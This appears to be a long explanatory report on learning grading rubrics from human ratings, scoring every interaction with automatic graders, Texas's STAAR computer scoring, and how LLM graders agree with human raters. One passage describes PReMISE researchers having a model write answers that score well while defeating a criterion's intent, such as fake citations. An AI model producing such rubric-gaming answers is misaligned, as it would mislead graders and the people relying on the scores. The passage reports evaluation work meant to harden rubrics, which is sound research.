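A language model first proposes principles that might explain the preferences. The method then groups similar principles by their embeddings and keeps one from each group. Finally, it tests how well the remaining principles predict the ratings and discards those that do badly.

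*Auto-Rubric* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which produced the rubric from 70 preferences described earlier, also searches for wording instead of adjusting weights. It proposes criteria from small parts of the data, then compresses them into a short rubric with broad headings and more specific points beneath.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the approach to images. A model that can read images receives a prompt, two pictures and a label showing which picture people preferred. It writes five candidate rubrics that might explain the choice. A separate check tests whether judging by each rubric selects the preferred picture. The model revises any rubric that fails and discards it if it still fails after a limited number of revisions. A language model then merges the remaining rubrics into one.

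Three models agreed with human preferences 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points more often when they had the merged rubric. For example, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B's agreement rose from 59.2% to 65.5% on edited images. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the three, gained the least or nearly the least on every test.

Some methods generate new criteria for every question. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) first have a language model analyse each of two answers separately and support every point with a quotation. For instance, if the user asked for no Python code and an answer includes some, the model must quote both the instruction and the code. The model then compares the two analyses and writes a few criteria that capture the difference. Liu and colleagues keep the criteria only if a judge using them picks the same answer as the rater.

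A smaller model was trained on 3,000 examples to write criteria for new questions. With those criteria, an off-the-shelf judge with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8% on three preference benchmarks. The best conventional reward model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 81.4%. Fine-tuning the judge as well raised its average to 87.0%.

Checking that a criterion reproduces the raters' label is a weak test if it uses the pair the criterion came from, because the model was shown which answer won before it wrote the criterion. For example, "The reply should promise a refund within five days" would pass on the refund chat it came from but be useless almost everywhere else. Merging criteria removes some that are too specific, but the rubric still needs to be tested on held-out ratings.

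### Revising criteria after mistakes

Another approach starts with a rough rubric and improves it where it fails. In a reflect-and-revise loop, a language model scores sample essays by the current rubric and explains each score. It then compares its scores with the teachers', looks for the cause of the largest differences, and rewrites the rubric. For example, if the model counted every spelling mistake and so gave 2s to essays that teachers gave 4s, it might add that spelling mistakes matter only when they obscure the meaning. The process then repeats with the new rubric.

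A rater's score shows that the rubric was wrong about an essay but not where. Margin comments are more informative because they point to a passage and name a problem. Yoshida and colleagues use them in Feedback-to-Rubrics, where each criterion states when it applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from neighbouring criteria, and includes examples of real comments.

To test the rubric, the researchers give a language model a passage on which an expert commented. The model predicts the comment and names the criteria it used. Another model scores the prediction from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the expert's point. The model that revises the rubric receives the prediction, the real comment and the criteria, so it can identify which criterion led to a poor prediction. It can then split a criterion that is too broad, clarify one that the predicting model misapplied, or add one that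 was missing. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version that did best on a separate set of comments.

On average over nine tasks, predictions scored 2.90 with no rubric, 4.66 with the first draft of the rubric and 4.93 after revision. Most of the improvement came from having a rubric at all. When the model was given similar past comments but no rubric, its predictions scored 3.97.

The gains varied widely between tasks. In the two tasks that used comments written by people, on research proposals and essays, the revised rubric raised the score by only 0.4 and 0.7 points. In the other seven, a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric, and the average gain was about 2.4 points. The essay task had little room for improvement, since predictions already scored 8 without a rubric, but the proposal task had plenty and its score rose only from 3.0 to 3.4. A standard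 seems much easier to recover when someone has already put it into words than when reviewers apply it only by habit.

Still, the revised proposal rubric was more detailed than the first draft, with nine criteria instead of five. The additions included a criterion for literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. The rubric also gained a criterion for praising strengths such as well-formulated limitations.

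### The rubric as a measuring instrument

A rubric can sound sensible and still produce bad scores. If it rewards answers that are "helpful, factual and clear", a language model may give top marks to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period. For this reason, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, evaluate the rubric and the model that applies it as a single measuring instrument. They ask whether

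- the criteria are well formed, so that each covers one quality that a reader can judge from the text
- different models, repeated runs and reworded criteria give similar scores
- the scores predict human preferences
- an answer can earn a high score while defeating the purpose of the criterion.

They tested rubrics from six methods, including *Inverse Constitutional AI*, *Auto-Rubric* and their own, on four sets of human preferences. No method did best on every measure.

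PReMISE builds its rubric from 1,000 pairs of answers. A language model lists the qualities on which each pair differs, which are then merged over repeated rounds. On one dataset, merging reduced 3,151 candidates to 711, and the final rubric kept 20 of them. The method merges two criteria only if no answer could score high on one and low on the other. Accuracy about biology and accuracy about database code therefore stay separate, even though their descriptions look alike.

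Roy and colleagues first chose criteria partly by how often they came up, and models using the resulting rubric agreed with human preferences 65.0% of the time. But a quality can distinguish many pairs of answers without making an answer better. Length is an obvious difference, for example, yet people may prefer the longer answer only half the time. When the researchers kept only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher, agreement rose to 68.6%.

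To test whether the rubric could be gamed, Roy and colleagues had one model write answers that would score well on a criterion while violating its intent. For a criterion about evidence, it might write something that looks like a citation but supports nothing. In 46.4% of attempts, the answer scored at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model confirmed that it violated the criterion's intent. They then revised the criteria, for example by capping the score when a key condition was missing or by naming things that should earn no credit. The rate fell to 36.0%, while agreement between the scoring models barely changed. These rates are approximate, because in a small sample, people agreed with the checking model on only 16 of the 22 answers it flagged.

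Auto-Rubric was the hardest of the six to fool, at 29.7%, but partly because its criteria so rarely applied that an attacker had little to exploit. On the one dataset where Roy and colleagues measured this, a typical criterion applied to only 3% of prompts.

### Are the criteria the raters' real reasons?

The criteria in a learned rubric can be signs of satisfaction rather than causes of it, so the rubric may not explain why raters gave the scores they did. "Gratitude" is at the top of SPUR's list, for example, but customers say thanks because they are already satisfied. All twenty of SPUR's Copilot criteria scored differently in liked and disliked conversations, but that is true of both signs and causes of satisfaction.

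Criteria about the assistant's behaviour can mislead in the same way. Suppose replies to debugging requests get better ratings when they include a code snippet. This may be because programmers want snippets, or because the assistant includes them mainly when it has understood the bug. A rubric that rewards snippets predicts the ratings in both cases, but adding snippets to wrong answers helps only if programmers want them.

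The rubric may also contain the language model's standard rather than the raters'. Most of these methods tell the model which item won and then ask for the reason. A capable model can nearly always produce one, because its training has already given it a detailed idea of what a good answer looks like. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* describes its rubrics as a way to bring out preference knowledge that the model already has. If the model's preferences resemble the raters', such a rubric will predict the raters' choices well even if very little of it came from them.

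One way to check is to take the rubric away. Roy and colleagues did so with two large models, which simply chose the better answer in each pair. The table shows how often their choices matched people's, averaged over the four datasets:

| Rubric in the prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| *Inverse Constitutional AI* | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| *Auto-Rubric* | 68.1% | 70.3% |
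| PReMISE, before selection | 65.2% | 67.9% |
| PReMISE, after selection | 68.6% | 70.5% |

The best rubric added 0.8 points for one model and 0.2 for the other. These gains are hard to distinguish from chance, because the figure for each dataset has a margin of error of one to two points. The smaller model Qwen3-32B did worse with the same rubric than with none. So when a strong model with a learned rubric agrees with raters 70% of the time, nearly all of that agreement may come from the model's own judgment.

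The ratings seem to have contributed more in other cases. SPUR beat the same GPT-4 without a rubric by seven points on Copilot, and its relearned rubrics beat the borrowed one. But GPT-4 read booking conversations as well as their labels when it learned the booking assistant's rubric, and it might have written much the same criteria from the conversations alone.

Accuracy also can't identify the raters' real reasons if many different rubrics are equally accurate. Liu and colleagues took an existing dataset in which most examples had at least seven criteria, randomly deleted some of the criteria, and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy was about 95.7% before the deletions and changed by no more than 0.42 points. If removing a criterion doesn't change the predictions, their accuracy isn't evidence that raters used that criterion.

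Changing the labels would give better evidence. Researchers could randomly reassign the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the conversations and run the method again. If GPT-4 still produced much the same criteria, those criteria couldn't have come from the ratings. Researchers could also recruit two groups of raters known to prefer different things, such as brief answers and detailed ones. Each group's rubric should then predict that group's ratings better than it predicts the other group's.

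Neither test separates causes from signs, because a sign of satisfaction also depends on the real labels. Separating them requires an experiment. For hired raters, researchers could prepare two versions of the refund chat that differ only in the date and see whether the scores change, then do the same with the customer's "thanks". For ratings by users, the service would have to vary the assistant's behaviour at random, for instance by including code snippets for half of the programmers who use it, and compare the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

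Researchers can also test whether a method recovers a rubric they already know. Yoshida and colleagues came closest to this in six fields where experts had written a reference rubric. A language model rated each learned rubric from 0 to 10 on how much of the reference it covered (coverage) and how well it avoided inappropriate criteria (precision). Ten rounds of revision raised coverage by an average of 1.17 points and lowered precision by 0.19. In health, coverage rose by 3.8 points, while in cybersecurity the revised rubric matched the reference less well overall than the first draft. Because a language model wrote the comments from the reference rubric, the test provides little evidence about standards that experts have never put into words. In a stronger test, researchers would train people to score by a secret rubric, then check whether the method could recover it from their scores.

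A written reason can be useful even before anyone has shown that it affected a rating. In one of Biyani and colleagues' debugging chats, GPT-4 noted that the assistant could not open a file the programmer had linked. The developers investigated and found that their interface gave programmers no adequate way to supply new files.

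## What changes when every interaction is scored instead of a sample?

Once a service has fitted a grader, scoring every chat costs only the computing, though at Bing Copilot's scale that was expensive enough that Lin and colleagues tried distillation. Scoring every chat can reveal things that a sample can't, but it also means relying on the grader for chats where nobody has checked its scores.

### What full coverage adds

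A sample usually misses rare failures. If one chat in 10,000 gives a customer dangerous advice, a million chats contain about 100 such cases, but a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any. A sample also includes few chats from small groups. If 0.5% of chats come from customers who write in Welsh, the sample has about five of them, compared with 5,000 in the full set.

Scoring every interaction also makes trends easier to see. A thousand ratings a month is about 33 a day. If 5% of chats are bad, chance typically moves the measured daily rate by about four percentage points, enough to hide a rise to 8%. With 33,000 scored chats a day, chance moves it by about a tenth of a point.

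Finally, some uses require a score for every case. An exam board has to give every student a result, and a service that wants to call back every customer it let down needs to know who they are.

These uses tolerate different errors. In an average over all chats, scores that are too high and too low cancel out. A constant offset doesn't affect a trend, because it is the same in both months. But errors don't cancel out in the score for a single student or customer.

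Scoring more chats doesn't remove systematic error. If the grader overrates Welsh chats by half a point, the average of 5,000 scores will be very precise but still half a point too high. To trust that average, the service has to assume that the unrated chats are similar enough to the rated ones for the grader to work equally well on both.

### Who gets rated

A random sample satisfies this assumption, apart from chance differences, for the period it comes from. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't, because users choose whether to give them.

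In *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents*, Park, Yuan and colleagues describe how Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, sometimes asked users "Did I answer your question?" For 4,729 exchanges with a yes or a no, trained annotators agreed with the user 97.4% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.79. The gap suggests that the answers were very lopsided. If users and annotators said no about equally often, only about 7% of the answers were no. One reason, according to Park and colleagues, is that Alexa can't ask for feedback when a user interrupts or ends the conversation, and those users are often dissatisfied.

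Self-selection changes what a grader learns even when every rating is honest. Suppose 2% of satisfied customers leave a thumb but only 1% of dissatisfied ones do (the numbers are invented). Take 1,000 similar chats, half of which satisfied the customer. They produce ten thumbs up and five thumbs down, so a grader trained with cross-entropy learns to predict 67% satisfaction instead of 50%. In general,

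odds among rated chats = true odds × (rating rate of satisfied customers / rating rate of dissatisfied customers)

The service could correct this by halving the odds, but only if it knew the two rating rates, which it would have to find by surveying a random set of customers. If the customers who give up and leave never rate anything, no rescaling can recover their opinions.

Park and colleagues used annotators' ratings to fill gaps in user feedback. Their system uses a user's own answer if there is one. Otherwise it uses a model fitted to user feedback, provided that the model covers that kind of request and is confident. For everything else, it uses a second model fitted to annotators' ratings of all kinds of exchange. Their test set matched the proportions of live traffic and used annotators' labels wherever Alexa could not have collected feedback. A test on the feedback alone would have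 left out many of the worst conversations.

Even a random sample goes out of date. The service may start selling insurance, so customers ask questions no rater has seen. Or the refund period may change from five days to ten, so a reply that deserved a 5 in March deserves a 2 in April. More ratings from before the change won't help in either case.

Changes in traffic can also create false trends. Suppose the grader scores long replies one point too high and everything else correctly. If the share of long replies rises from 20% to 50%, the average score goes up by 0.3 points with no change in quality. A manager could easily mistake this for an improvement, since the grader hasn't changed.

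### The arithmetic of rare faults

Finding rare failures is perhaps the best reason to score everything, but it is also where an accurate grader can mislead most. Suppose 1,000 of a million chats are bad, and the grader is right 95% of the time on good and bad chats alike:

| | Grader flags it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad chats** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| **Good chats** | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
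| **Total** | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 flags are correct, or about one in 54. Good chats outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of the good chats produces far more false flags than true ones. A manager who counted every flagged chat as bad would report that 5.1% of chats were bad, when the true figure is 0.1%.

The flags still help staff choose which chats to read. Staff would find 950 bad chats by reading the 50,900 flagged ones, compared with about 51 if they read the same number at random. To make half the flags correct, the service would have to cut false alarms from 5% of good chats to about 0.1% while still catching 950 bad ones. Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false alarms but usually means missing more bad chats.

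The service would also struggle to measure how good its grader is. A random sample of 1,000 rated chats contains about one bad chat, too few to estimate what share of bad chats the grader catches. Even if the grader raised no false alarms in that sample, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.3% (the usual 95% upper limit), or about 3,000 false flags in a million chats. Raters therefore need to look at many more bad chats than a random sample provides. They could find some by searching complaints, but those chats may differ from the bad chats that nobody complains about.

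A second check helps if its mistakes differ from the grader's. If people reread all 50,900 flagged chats and were also right 95% of the time, independently of the grader, they would uphold the flags on about 900 bad chats and 2,500 good ones. The share of correct flags would rise from 2% to 27%. Running the same grader again would probably produce much the same flags.

### When one grader makes every mistake

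Suppose 20 people share the scoring, and one of them wrongly believes that store credit counts as a refund. That person misjudges about a twentieth of the chats in which an assistant offers store credit, and a second person who scores the same chat differently can expose the mistake. An automated grader that has learned the same rule misjudges all of those chats, and its scores are consistent with one another, so comparing them doesn't expose the mistake.

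The effect on averages is easy to calculate. Let the error on each chat have a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors on any two chats. For the average of n chats, the error has a standard deviation of

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If grading errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average error across 10,000 chats has a standard deviation 0.01 times that of a single chat's error. If the correlation between errors is 0.1, the ratio is 0.32, and scoring another million chats would hardly change it. Human raters also share some errors, especially if they had the same training, but errors that differ between raters can offset each other, which isn't possible with a single grader.

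A mistake that the grader repeats is easier to correct than one made by human raters. Once somebody finds the store-credit mistake, the service can fix the grader and rescore every chat. With human raters, it would have to retrain 20 people and pay them to rescore the chats. But the grader's mistake is hard to find because its scores never conflict with each other, so someone outside the system has to look for it.

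### Computer scoring in Texas

Texas uses this method to score millions of answers on its school exams, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). A redesign gave the exams six to seven times as many questions with written answers. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024 because it had begun to use an automated scoring engine.

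The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how developers train the scoring engine. Teachers and other educators first agree on scores for sample answers that illustrate each level of the rubric. Human scorers study these examples and must pass a test before scoring. Developers then fit the engine to human-scored answers from field tests, and the agency requires it to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. The Tribune reports that the original sample was 3,000 answers, which went through two rounds of human scoring. The engine has been in use since December 2023 and doesn't change as it scores students' answers. Only people score answers in Spanish.

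The spring 2024 reading and language arts exams produced 9.69 million written answers. The engine scored all of them, and people then scored 28.2% without seeing the engine's scores. Wherever a person scored an answer, that score counted. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives three reasons for sending an answer to a person:

- **Random check.** About 10% of answers went to people so that the agency could compare their scores with the engine's.
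- **Unusual answers.** About 2% went because, for example, they used words that were absent from the engine's training data.
- **Low confidence.** About 16% went because the engine seemed likely to be wrong. A separate model predicts whether the engine's score will match the final human score, and people take the answers in the lowest tenth. The share was above 10% because the agency used two versions of the engine that spring, and each flagged its own lowest tenth.

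The low-confidence answers were indeed harder. The table shows how often two scores for the same short answer were identical:

| Answers | Two people | Engine and final human score |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low confidence | 78.9% | 72.5% |

On the low-confidence answers, agreement between people fell by 6 points, and the engine's agreement with people fell by 15. Sending these answers to people therefore made sense, though people often disagreed about them too. But routing by confidence can't catch answers the engine scores wrongly with high confidence. Only the random check can measure how often that happens.

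To keep up with changes in incoming answers, the agency's contractor, Cambium Assessment, also retrained the engine on that spring's answers a few days after the exams closed, then rescored everything. However, the retraining data came from the first answers that people had finished scoring, mostly ones on which two raters agreed, so they were probably easier than average. On short answers held out from that batch, the engine matched human scores 87.8% of the time, only slightly above the 87.1% for the full random check. The 87.1% is slightly inflated because the full check included the answers used for retraining.

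The random check did not cover essays that fixed rules had given a zero. These were essays of eight words or fewer, essays that were at least 80% copied from the exam materials, and a few other kinds. They made up about 10% of all essays, or more than 300,000. Most of the zeros may well be right, but the agreement figures provide no evidence about them.

The random check covered students from different groups, and the engine's scores agreed with human scores about equally well for most of them. For boys and for students still learning English, agreement on one tenth-grade question fell slightly short of the agency's standard.

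One third-grade reading question shows how a repeated error can remain despite all this. In the random check, people gave answers an average of 0.81 points out of 2, while the engine gave 0.91. The gap was 0.13 standard deviations, just inside the agency's limit of 0.15. People scored 37% of the answers to this question, which lowered the average final score to 0.87. That is still 0.06 above the human average, or roughly 20,000 extra points over about 342,000 answers, and schools were unlikely to complain about scores that were too high.

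### What the rescoring requests show

Texas schools complained about low scores. A school district or parent can ask for a person to rescore a written answer. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports 2,758 such requests for reading exams in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores. The automated scoring engine had given 58% of the original scores and people the other 42%.

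It is tempting to conclude that the engine made more mistakes than people did. But that depends on how many of the answers sent for review had come from each, and the published figures don't include this. If each request concerned one score, the possibilities look like this:

| Share of requests first scored by the engine | Engine's scores raised | People's scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
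| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

The last row uses the engine's approximate share of all final scores in spring 2024. If the requests had the same mix of engine and human scores, people's scores were nearly twice as likely to go up as the engine's. That wouldn't prove that people were less accurate, because the engine had low confidence on more than half of the answers people scored in 2024.

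The requests were not a random sample either. In Arlington, staff looked for students whose scores seemed low compared with their classroom work, according to Audacy's *Arlington ISD plans appeal of STAAR test results*. Schools also had a reason to be selective, because they pay $50 if the score doesn't change, according to *STAAR and AI*, a guide from ESC Region 13, a regional support centre for schools. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reported that 35% of the 5,420 exams Dallas sent came back with higher scores. Statewide, Menchaca's figures imply that roughly 31% of requests succeeded in 2025 and 21% in 2026. The drop may mean that districts sent weaker cases as the practice spread. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth in requests to greater awareness of the process.

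Some of the increases probably reflect ordinary disagreement between readers. On two-point questions in 2024, two people gave different scores to about 24% of answers. If a new reader rescored a random selection of answers by the same standard, about 12% would go up, because about half of the disagreements would be in that direction. The share would be higher for answers that a school had picked because the first score looked low.

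San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a reprint of Menchaca's report, adds that scores changed for fewer than 0.5% of written answers on the reading exams. That isn't an error rate either, because nobody reread most of the other answers. The random check is much better evidence of the engine's accuracy, since schools had no influence over which answers it included.

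The number of zeros on writing questions rose sharply in the first round of computer scoring. Critics objected, but the agency pointed to other causes, such as the many students retaking the exam. Human scores for a random selection of the same answers could settle the dispute, which a count of zeros can't do.

The agency's main argument for the engine is cost. Its spokesperson told Menchaca that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. The engine alone decided about 7 million scores in spring 2024, so at that volume the saving would be around $2 to $3 per answer. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong score harms a student or a school, which the estimate leaves out. In Arlington, an appeal over low writing scores raised the state's letter grades for six schools, according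 to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*.

The requests are separate from the state's annual accuracy review, which also raised scores in 2026. Menchaca (2026) reports in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that experts in that review rescored questions that students answer with a number, word or phrase. About 27,200 students gained credit, or 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams. The engine had not scored any of those answers, so the review is not evidence for or against it.

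Since December 2025 the state has also rescored some essays without waiting for a request. The Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that a new law requires automatic hand rescoring of some exams from the 2027–28 school year, and that the agency decided to start early. An essay qualifies when the student is one point short of the next performance level. Human readers therefore recheck the cases where a small error matters most, regardless of the engine's confidence. But the rule misses errors in the other direction, because an essay doesn't get a second reading when a generous score put the student into a level by one point.

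## How closely do automatic graders agree with human raters?

In studies from 2026, agreement between automatic graders and human raters ranged from a QWK of 0.18, for essays by people learning English, to a correlation of 0.96, for factual points in security advice. Most of these studies used prompted graders, so they show how well a language model applies a rubric before anyone fits the grader to human ratings. Fitting might remove some of the errors these studies found.

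### Agreement between raters

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares automatic graders with human raters on 5,003 judgments. Each judgment applies one criterion, such as grammar, to one item, such as a learner's essay. The judgments came from seven public benchmarks, which the researchers divided into nine panels. The two panels on chemistry answers and chatbots' health advice have yes/no criteria, and the other seven use ordered levels.

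Three of the graders were inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), which the researchers only prompted. The other two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The researchers didn't fit either to the panels, but the Decider's training data included ratings from HelpSteer2, one of the benchmarks, and TypeSafe doesn't disclose Jev's.

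The table shows the average QWK for Jev and the three language models on the panels with ordered levels. The last column compares each rater with the average of the other raters.

| Panel | Graders with one another | Graders with raters | Rater with other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single turns in a dialogue (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
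| Assistants' replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in chats about a topic (USR) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in chats between personas (USR) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On whole dialogues, the automatic graders' agreement with human raters was low (QWK 0.35), but the raters agreed with each other even less (0.29). On the essays, the graders agreed with human raters far less than a second human rater would have.

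It may seem odd that graders matched raters better than raters matched one another on four panels. Part of the reason is that the graders had a slightly steadier target, since their scores were compared with the average of all the raters. But noise in the ratings also matters. If a grader's errors are independent of the raters' random errors, then

correlation with ratings = correlation with true scores × √(reliability of the ratings)

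If ratings have a reliability of 0.5, two raters would have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, while a perfect grader would have a correlation of 0.71 with a single rating. QWK behaves similarly. Human-to-human agreement is therefore a useful reference point, but a grader's agreement with a human rater can be higher.

Agreeing with the raters more often than a human rater does can also be very weak evidence that a grader works well. On the long answers, the three language models chose the raters' level 65% to 72% of the time, compared with 55% for a human rater. But a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the raters' level 68% of the time. On HelpSteer2, giving every reply the same level for a criterion matched the raters 60% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the language models did. The Decider reached 63%, but it had trained on ratings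 from that benchmark.

### Right order, wrong level

Some of the disagreement on the learners' essays comes from automatic graders being harsher than the raters. Raters put 36% of their judgments in the top two levels, while Jev and the language models put at most 4% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the graders' rubric left out, but they haven't tested this by adding the conventions to the rubric. They can't explain why the Decider is an exception. When it rated the essays on a scale, it matched the raters' level 51.0% of the time, about as often as a second rater did (51.4%).

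Even the offset depends on how researchers round the raters' average scores. Each essay had two raters, and nearly half of the averages fell halfway between two levels. When the Decider chose from a list of options, it was 0.46 levels too harsh on average if those averages were rounded up, but had almost no offset if they were rounded down.

A grader can score much further above or below human raters on average and still rank items fairly well. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven prompted graders mark 56 projects by statistics students that teaching assistants had already marked. The comparison covers 22 criteria worth 100 points in total.

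| Grader | Correlation with teaching assistants | Offset (points) | Average miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.74 | −41.2 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.71 | −21.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.70 | −40.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.69 | −10.2 | 13.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.68 | −26.9 | 27.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.61 | −48.1 | 48.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | −6.3 | 14.0 |

Opus 5.5 ranked the projects most like the teaching assistants did, but its marks were about 41 points lower than theirs on average. Its average error, ignoring direction, was almost the same size, so it must have marked nearly every project too low. A project the teaching assistants gave 80 would get about 39. The university could correct most of this error by adding 41 points to every mark.

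Haiku 4.5, which marked only 50 of the 56 projects, gave marks about as close to the teaching assistants' as Gemini's. But it ranked the projects much less well, and adding a constant to every mark can't fix that. A university that has some human marks can use them to correct a grader's offset, so it should choose a grader mainly by its correlation with human marks. If it plans to use the raw marks, it should also choose a grader with a small offset.

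The graders used a slightly modified rubric and had no record of whether the students' code ran, which may have affected their marks. The correlation of 0.74 is also hard to judge without knowing how well two teaching assistants would agree.

### Marks pulled towards the middle

A grader may also be too generous to weak work and too harsh on strong work. *AI in University Assessment*, from the Cambridge-led research project OpRaise, reports this pattern in psychology essays. For the study, 125 students at three British universities volunteered 761 essays that examiners had already marked. The researchers tried 27 prompts on each of three language models, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

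They used 153 of the essays to choose the best prompts and to decide how much weight to give each model's mark in a combined mark. The final comparison included these essays, so the results may slightly overstate the agreement with examiners. The table compares the combined marks with the examiners'. A "band" is a British degree class, such as a First or an Upper Second.

| University | Same band | Average miss (marks out of 100) | QWK |
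|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

OpRaise describes the Cambridge QWK as close to the level expected between two human markers, whose agreement on essays is also often moderate, but it gives no human-to-human figure for these essays. The differences between the universities may come from their assignments, students or marking practices, so a university can't assume that another university's result applies to its own essays.

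Essays that examiners had marked at 75 got several points less from all three models, and essays marked at 50 got several points more. Some prompts described the usual distribution of marks and warned against bunching them in the middle, but even the best prompts didn't solve the problem. Combining the models didn't solve it either, because they all erred in the same direction.

Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect grader. The essays with the highest marks include some that examiners overrated by chance, and a perfect grader would mark those lower. Its marks would also vary less than the examiners' marks. Their standard deviation would be the examiners' standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the reliability, or 77% of it if the reliability were 0.6.

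The models' marks had between 47% and 82% of the examiners' spread. The highest figure could be harmless, but the lowest, for Gemini on the Cambridge essays, would be harmless only if the examiners' marks had a reliability as low as 0.22. No grader could then be expected to correlate above 0.47 with the examiners, yet the combined marks had a rank correlation of 0.65 with theirs at Cambridge, so Gemini was bunching its marks too closely.

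The models' marks also rose with an essay's length, the complexity of its sentences and the range of its vocabulary. These effects were fairly small, and vocabulary's was the strongest. The examiners' marks were almost unrelated to these features. A university that used the models might therefore reward students for an elaborate style, which its own examiners don't do.

A second British study, Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in higher education*, also found that language models marked essays lower than people did when the human mark was high, and higher when it was low. The largest difference on a single essay was 40 marks. But its language models usually gave higher average marks than people did, whereas all seven of Alexander's graders gave lower ones. Language models can be harsher or more generous than people, so a service has to measure the offset for its own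 task and grader.

### Facts are easier to grade than tone

Automatic graders and human raters agree much more when judging whether an answer contains a particular fact. For *HelpBench*, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) wrote a rubric for each of 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security. One question is why a "bridge" hides the use of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. An answer earns five points for explaining that extra software can disguise Tor traffic. It also earns points for avoiding mistakes, such as stating that bridges don't hide the use of Tor. Other criteria apply to every question and cover delivery, including tone and clarity.

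The grader was a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.85 overall, 0.96 on factual criteria and 0.78 on delivery criteria. Meiklejohn and colleagues attribute the lower correlation on delivery to the subjectivity of those criteria, which both the experts and the grader may have applied inconsistently.

These figures may be somewhat high for two reasons. The researchers refined the descriptions of the delivery criteria until the correlation with the experts stopped improving, and they report no test on new answers. The experts also discussed each score and settled every disagreement, which probably made the scores less noisy but leaves no figure for how well two experts agree when they work independently.

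The factual criteria are easier partly because experts had already decided what a correct answer about Tor must contain, so the grader only had to look for it. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how much this preparation matters. Six prompted graders marked answers to Taiwanese national exam questions, with different amounts of guidance. Lin measured their consistency by the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders.

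On 12 questions, the graders' intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.880 when they had the full rubric. It was 0.888 without the detailed criteria and levels, but with the official answer where one existed. When Lin removed the official answer as well, the ICC fell to 0.628, and average scores rose by 7% of full marks. The graders could still separate good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question, which they could solve themselves, but they did much worse on questions they could check only against the official answer.

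In Lin's experiment, the graders gave nearly the same scores to all six sets of essays, regardless of how much guidance the graders had. Either the essays were equally good or the graders couldn't tell them apart, and only human marks could show which.

### When graders agree with one another

In Lin's main experiment, the six graders gave 3,456 marks to answers to 24 questions. The choice of grader accounted for 0.2% of the variation in scores, while the answer being marked accounted for 95.6%. More expensive models gave almost the same scores as cheaper ones. A service could reasonably conclude that it doesn't matter which of these graders it uses.

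But the experiment doesn't show that the scores were right, because no person marked the answers. Lin checked the graders on blank answer sheets, which always got zero, and on the official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks. These checks rule out a grader that gives everything 80%, but they don't rule out the possibility that all the graders give 6 points to a half-right answer that should get 4.

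On the psychology essays, the QWK between any two language models was above 0.74, higher than the QWK between the models' combined marks and the examiners' marks at any of the universities. OpRaise had each model mark 100 essays repeatedly over five days, and Gemini and Claude gave identical marks at least 98% of the time.

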